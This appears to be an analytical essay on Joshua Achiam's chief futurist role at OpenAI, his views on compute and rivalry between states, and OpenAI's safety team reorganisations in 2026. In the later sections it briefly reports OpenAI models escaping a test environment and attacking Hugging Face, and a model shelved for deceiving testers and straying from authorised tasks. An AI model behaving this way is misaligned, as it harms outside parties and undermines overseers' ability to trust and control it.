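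Achiam sorted AI's effects into four kinds. The first is social: AI changes how people relate to each other and even how they think, because they now talk their ideas through with it. The second is economic, through changes to work. The third is faster science, and the fourth is a change in what makes a country powerful and secure. Each affects the others. For example, a new material can make a product cheaper, ruin the firms that made it the old way and change the towns that depended on them. In the thread behind his talk at The Curve, Achiam predicted that change would show first in the prices of goods and labour, then in the strategies of businesses and countries, and finally in people's ideas of what their lives are for.

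Achiam worried most about the speed of change. The agricultural revolution took millennia, the industrial revolution centuries and the internet decades, but he expected AI to transform the world in "just a few years". *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference, defends the rival view that AI is a "normal technology" unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. Achiam's best evidence for such a rapid transformation was that hundreds of millions of people had taken up ChatGPT in about three years. This shows fast adoption, but people can adopt a tool long before they reorganise their companies and schools around it. Achiam partly conceded this when he said that society was changing more slowly than the technology.

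Achiam favoured new or larger social safety nets because markets might not adapt in time. He also wanted everyone to have access to AI and know how to use it, which he saw as essential to a society's resilience. His example was IBM, whose shares had fallen by about 10% on talk that an AI product could write COBOL, an old programming language that many financial systems still use. He suggested IBM might gain in the end because customers already trusted it and its experts could use the same tools.

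That may be true of IBM, but a lone COBOL programmer with the same tools could still lose income if thousands of others can suddenly do the job. Wider access also benefits a company that sells it, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Achiam's own thinking about computing power raises a bigger problem, because two people with the same model don't have equal access if one can pay for much more computing time.

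### Test-time compute and rival states

Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers. With more of it, a model can explore and compare more possibilities before it replies. Achiam made test-time compute a main focus of his new work in 2026, and in the talk he used chess to explain why it matters to states.

Achiam said that a chess program searching ten moves ahead would probably always beat one searching five. A state with far more compute should likewise get better strategic advice, so rival states have a reason to seek at least as much compute. But a state that pulls too far ahead threatens the others. Achiam compared the situation to the 1950s and 1960s, when strategists had to work out how to win a nuclear conflict and how to stop one from escalating. He wanted similar research on AI, because "we need off ramps".

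Even in chess, looking further ahead takes much more compute. With about 30 legal moves in each position, a program that checks every line must examine about 24 million lines to look five moves ahead and about 590 trillion to look ten moves ahead. Ten times the compute lets it look less than one move further. Real programs do much better by ignoring most lines, but a program with far more compute than another may still look only slightly further ahead.

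The chess analogy is even weaker when applied to governments, which hide their plans and break rules, whereas chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board. Forecasting errors also add up. If an adviser predicts each step correctly nine times in ten, and the mistakes are independent, a five-step forecast is right 59% of the time and a ten-step forecast only 35%. More thinking helps only if it improves the individual predictions. War can also ruin both states, including the winner, whereas a chess player is never worse off winning than drawing.

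*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which Achiam co-wrote, makes the argument more carefully. It defines a planner's horizon as the number of steps over which the planner can reliably judge consequences despite noise and limited time. Some attractive moves are traps whose drawbacks appear only after a certain number of steps. If the drawbacks appear after seven steps, a state that sees ten steps ahead can set the trap, and a state that sees only five will fall into it. Seeing six steps ahead wouldn't help the weaker state, but seeing seven would, so small differences in compute may suddenly matter a great deal. Pruet and colleagues also suggest that AI might one day work out what governments said in secret, which would make statecraft more like chess. They leave open whether compute will be decisive, and warn that a country could weaken itself by spending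 too much on it.

OpenAI's written summary of the talk was less cautious. It presented investment in compute as a foundation of "national power and global stability", a conclusion that serves OpenAI's interests because the company needs enormous amounts of compute. Achiam's argument gives at least as much reason for worry, since each state's investment can make its rivals feel less safe.

### Uncertainty as a strategic risk

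Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, and none was confident they could predict AI's effects. One, the retired general Jack Shanahan, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. The paper describes the range of uncertainty as "so large as to be unhelpful". Sasha Baker summarizes this uncertainty as "itself a source of strategic risk", and the paper supports that reading.

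One danger is that governments do nothing, because costly preparations look premature while experts disagree. The present calm may therefore be a "false stability". Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and submarines that the United States has yet to deploy might no longer be able to hide. Nuclear deterrence relies partly on submarines staying hidden.

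The other danger is that a government strikes first. If AI improves gradually, a country that is behind has little reason to attack the leader's data centres. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, it may prefer an attack to permanent defeat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it values the losses from an attack at 20 and the losses from being overtaken at 100. It would then do better to attack if it thought the chance of a sudden leap was above 20%. When respectable experts give estimates on both sides of that figure, a frightened government can find support for war. Better forecasts could therefore make peace more secure, or less secure if the evidence pointed to a sudden leap.

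Pruet and colleagues ask AI companies to help reduce the uncertainty, and they propose two measurements. National Inference Compute would track how much model output of a given quality a country can sustain. Compute Mobilization Latency would estimate how long a government needs to redirect its computing power in an emergency. These figures could reassure a government that overestimates its rival, but governments might compete to improve them. The figures also would not show what the computers are working on. Pruet and colleagues warn that a country's rival may be unable to see advances made in a small data centre, so even an accurate count of the country's compute would give little warning of a breakthrough.

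## The end of the team, the chief futurist role and Achiam's departure

### The break-up of the team

In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the mission alignment team "in recent weeks" and moved its staff elsewhere in the company. OpenAI confirmed the change to TechCrunch, saying it involved six or seven people and was a routine reorganisation of the kind that happens in a fast-moving company. A spokesperson said the former members would do similar work in their new roles, but OpenAI did not disclose the roles, according to Data Phoenix.

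Without that information, "similar work" is hard to assess. Someone who had explained the mission to new employees could do much the same in a communications team, but someone who had advised on whether a decision was fair to the public would need to be included in executives' discussions of such decisions. OpenAI didn't say whether anyone was.

Journalists disagreed about what kind of team OpenAI had dissolved. Data Phoenix counted it as the second mission-focused group that OpenAI had dissolved, after Superalignment. In July The Next Web wrongly called it the successor to Superalignment, which was a technical research team. A month later the same outlet left mission alignment out of a list of the safety structures OpenAI had taken apart. That list included AGI Readiness, whose main job had been to advise executives and the board, so the omission can't be explained by saying the list covered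 only technical teams.

### The new job

Achiam announced his new role on 11 February. As chief futurist he would support OpenAI's mission by "studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community, joined him. Achiam wrote that they would look for risks early enough for scientists and policymakers to act, and for good developments that better information could speed up. They planned to publish their research and to meet experts through the OpenAI Forum, the company's community of about 60,000 people interested in AI.

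They were most interested in indirect effects. Achiam's example was the World Wide Web, which led to online shopping but also let people download designs for 3D-printed guns. Together with later technologies, it gave private firms access to satellite intelligence that only militaries used to have. Nobody would have discovered these effects by testing a web browser, and Achiam expected AI to have an even wider range of them.

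The subject of Achiam's work changed less than his title. Pruet and colleagues' paper on international security is dated 6 February, five days before the announcement, so the interviews for it probably began while he still held his old post.

The larger change was that Achiam's job description no longer included OpenAI itself. In 2024 Altman had asked him to get the company's parts and culture right. The 2026 announcement is about economies, governments and scientific fields, and doesn't mention OpenAI's own conduct. Achiam had previously explained the mission to both staff and the public, but he now addressed mainly the public, outside experts and policymakers.

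Achiam had little formal authority in either job. As chief futurist he had one named colleague instead of a small team, and the announcement did not say whether he still reported to Altman. He kept part of his old advisory role, since he still joined internal discussions about OpenAI's technology. But executives can more easily leave someone out of a discussion about the company's conduct if that conduct is no longer in his job description.

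### What the chief futurist produced

In his February talk, Achiam called the role "novel and experimental" and said he hoped that he and Pruet would publish a piece roughly every two weeks, each exploring one social, economic, scientific or security question in depth. At that rate they would have published about ten pieces between the talk and his last day, but no such series seems to have appeared. He also counted explanatory writing for colleagues as part of a good week, so the public output may understate his work.

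Apart from the security paper and the talk, his main public work was a discussion with Altman and the OpenAI researcher Adrien Ecoffet on 6 April. OpenAI had just released policy proposals for a world with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists some of them, including legal limits on how governments use AI and a system for companies to report failures and near misses to the authorities. OpenAI also proposed "structured, representative processes" through which the public could help design and align AI systems. This proposal begins to address the question, left open in Achiam's talk, of who would speak for society when it negotiates over acceptable risk.

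Ecoffet described working on the document with other researchers, but Achiam's part in writing it is unclear. In the discussion, recorded in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), Achiam said that the people in charge of the technology had a "special responsibility" to see that it benefited everyone and not just the very wealthy. He also raised biological threats to the food supply, a danger he thought people neglected. He said that protecting the food supply on a large scale costs too much today, but that AI could bring the price down. This is a good example of what a futurist can add, because the weakness would exist without AI and a company testing its own models might easily miss it.

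The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) also gave Achiam's title as chief futurist when he testified about OpenAI's past in the Musk trial in May.

### The departure and Strategic Futures

On 7 July Achiam announced that he was leaving and that his last day would be 24 July. He gave no specific reason in his message. He wrote that people could now pursue the mission outside a frontier lab, as the companies building the most capable models call themselves.

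Achiam's statement doesn't contradict the charter's argument for staying at the cutting edge, which was about what OpenAI had to do as an organisation. It also fits his belief that society has to decide which risks are acceptable, because much of that work happens in legislatures, schools and workplaces. But someone who had lost faith in the company could have written the same sentence. Achiam had a financial reason to be tactful, since he owned a large stake in OpenAI and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Yet he had criticised it over the subpoenas when he thought doing so might end his career.

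News coverage offered two explanations for Achiam's departure, neither of which his message supports. The headline of 吕's report for Yicai linked it to a widening rift at OpenAI between commercial goals and safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* described it as part of a wave of departures that included the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer. It quoted one unnamed source who saw the wave as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, but who did not single out Achiam.

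Little public information exists about what he has done since. The venture capital firm a16z posted his interview with Theo Jaffee on 4 August, eleven days after his last day, and still called him OpenAI's chief futurist, so he may well have recorded it before he left. The August accounts of the departures in Axios and The Next Web don't mention a new employer.

OpenAI was also setting up a team called Strategic Futures under Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who often criticises both the industry and the government. Ball was due to start on 6 July, the day before Achiam's announcement. He said in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* that he would work on the company's policy for the most advanced AI and on its internal governance.

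No source says that Ball replaced Achiam, although the dates and the team's name could suggest it. Axios did not mention Achiam in its report on Ball's hiring. The chief futurist's job description did not include internal governance, which is closer to the work Altman gave Achiam in 2024. OpenAI had ended that job five months before Ball was due to arrive.

### The reorganisation of technical safety

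In July OpenAI also merged its safety teams into research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Heidecke had worked on model alignment and tests for dangerous abilities.

Chen argued that integration would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. If a model starts deceiving its testers halfway through training, a safety researcher who works with the training team can ask for a change that week, but one who sees only the finished model has to ask the company to throw away months of work. Critics replied that safety staff who report to a research leader have less power to delay a product. Both points can be true, because integration helps people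 find problems early but leaves the decision to managers who also want the model finished.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping to create biological weapons, and designed ways to contain the danger. OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

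The disagreement is mostly about the word "disbanded". The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that nobody disputes the division of the work by subject. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, moved to studying AI that improves itself. Dividing the work puts each expert closer to the engineers, but some dangers involve more than one subject. If a model could break into a laboratory's computers and use the biological data it found there, the cyber and biology leaders might each see only half the problem, and Jain would have to put the halves together.

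OpenAI could still hold back a model after these changes. In early August it slowed development of its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

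These decisions are good evidence that the reorganisations had not left technical safety powerless. They don't show that the new structure works better than the old one, since a separate safety group might have found the same faults sooner.

The merger, the dispute over Preparedness and the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra all concern technical safety. They show who examines OpenAI's models and what happens when a model does badly. They don't show who at OpenAI would object to an unfair legal demand or to a plan that enriched shareholders at the public's expense. The decision to shelve the model is somewhat relevant to the mission, because OpenAI gave up a planned release while preparing for a stock market listing, when it had strong reasons to impress investors. But a company also has commercial reasons not to sell a model that deceives its customers, so putting the mission first was fairly easy in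 this case.

Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left, after less than a year. Her departure may be more relevant to mission alignment than Heidecke's because her title suggests that her work was closer to Achiam's, though Axios did not describe her duties.

### Did the work continue?

OpenAI says the mission alignment staff continued similar work on other teams, but critics can argue that the company removed the people whose job was to hold it to its mission.

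There is a reasonable case for spreading such work out. If a company has a mission team, other employees can start to treat the mission as that team's problem. A product manager who has to consider the public interest personally may do more good than an adviser who hears about the product a week before launch. OpenAI also kept the team's staff, and researchers outside any mission team worked on the April proposals for sharing the benefits of AI. However, those proposals were mainly for governments and other institutions to carry out, so they are weak evidence that anyone was examining OpenAI's own decisions.

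Chen's argument for integrating safety doesn't apply well to mission alignment. Moving a tester into the research group brings the tester closer to the model. But senior executives decide on restructurings and lawsuits, and Achiam already reported to Altman, the most senior of them. Sending Achiam's staff to other teams probably took them further from those decisions. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to March 25, 2026* (2026), an issue of a commentary newsletter, noted that Altman was also handing over direct control of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres. It isn't clear whether this affected Achiam, but it suggests that people whose main concern was risk were finding it harder to get access to Altman.

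The critics' account has problems too. It depends on the team having had the power to constrain OpenAI, but all the reliable evidence points to an advisory role. It may also imply that the company wanted to silence Achiam, who had attacked the subpoenas four months before the news of the break-up, but no source connects his criticism to the break-up. OpenAI later put him on stage with Altman in April, and he testified warmly about the company in May. Although those appearances suited OpenAI and neither required him to question its decisions, a company trying to sideline a critic would be unlikely to give him so much attention.

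When OpenAI ended the team, it removed a recognised reason for its members to object. In October 2025 Achiam defended his public criticism by saying he thought his role obliged him to speak. If a former member of his team now worked for the legal department and thought a subpoena was too broad, they would have to challenge their own manager without such a role to justify it. Some people would do so anyway, but fewer than if objecting were part of their job.

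The evidence therefore supports OpenAI's claim that it kept the team's members, but gives little support to the idea that it continued their work of questioning the company's conduct. Ball's team is the most likely to take on that work. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer who had defended the subpoenas, said he expected disagreements with Ball and wanted him to "pressure-test and shape our thinking". But internal governance can also mean drawing up committees and procedures without asking who benefits from the resulting decisions. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if Ball's team, or anyone else at the company, objected to a decision like the subpoenas and OpenAI changed it in response.
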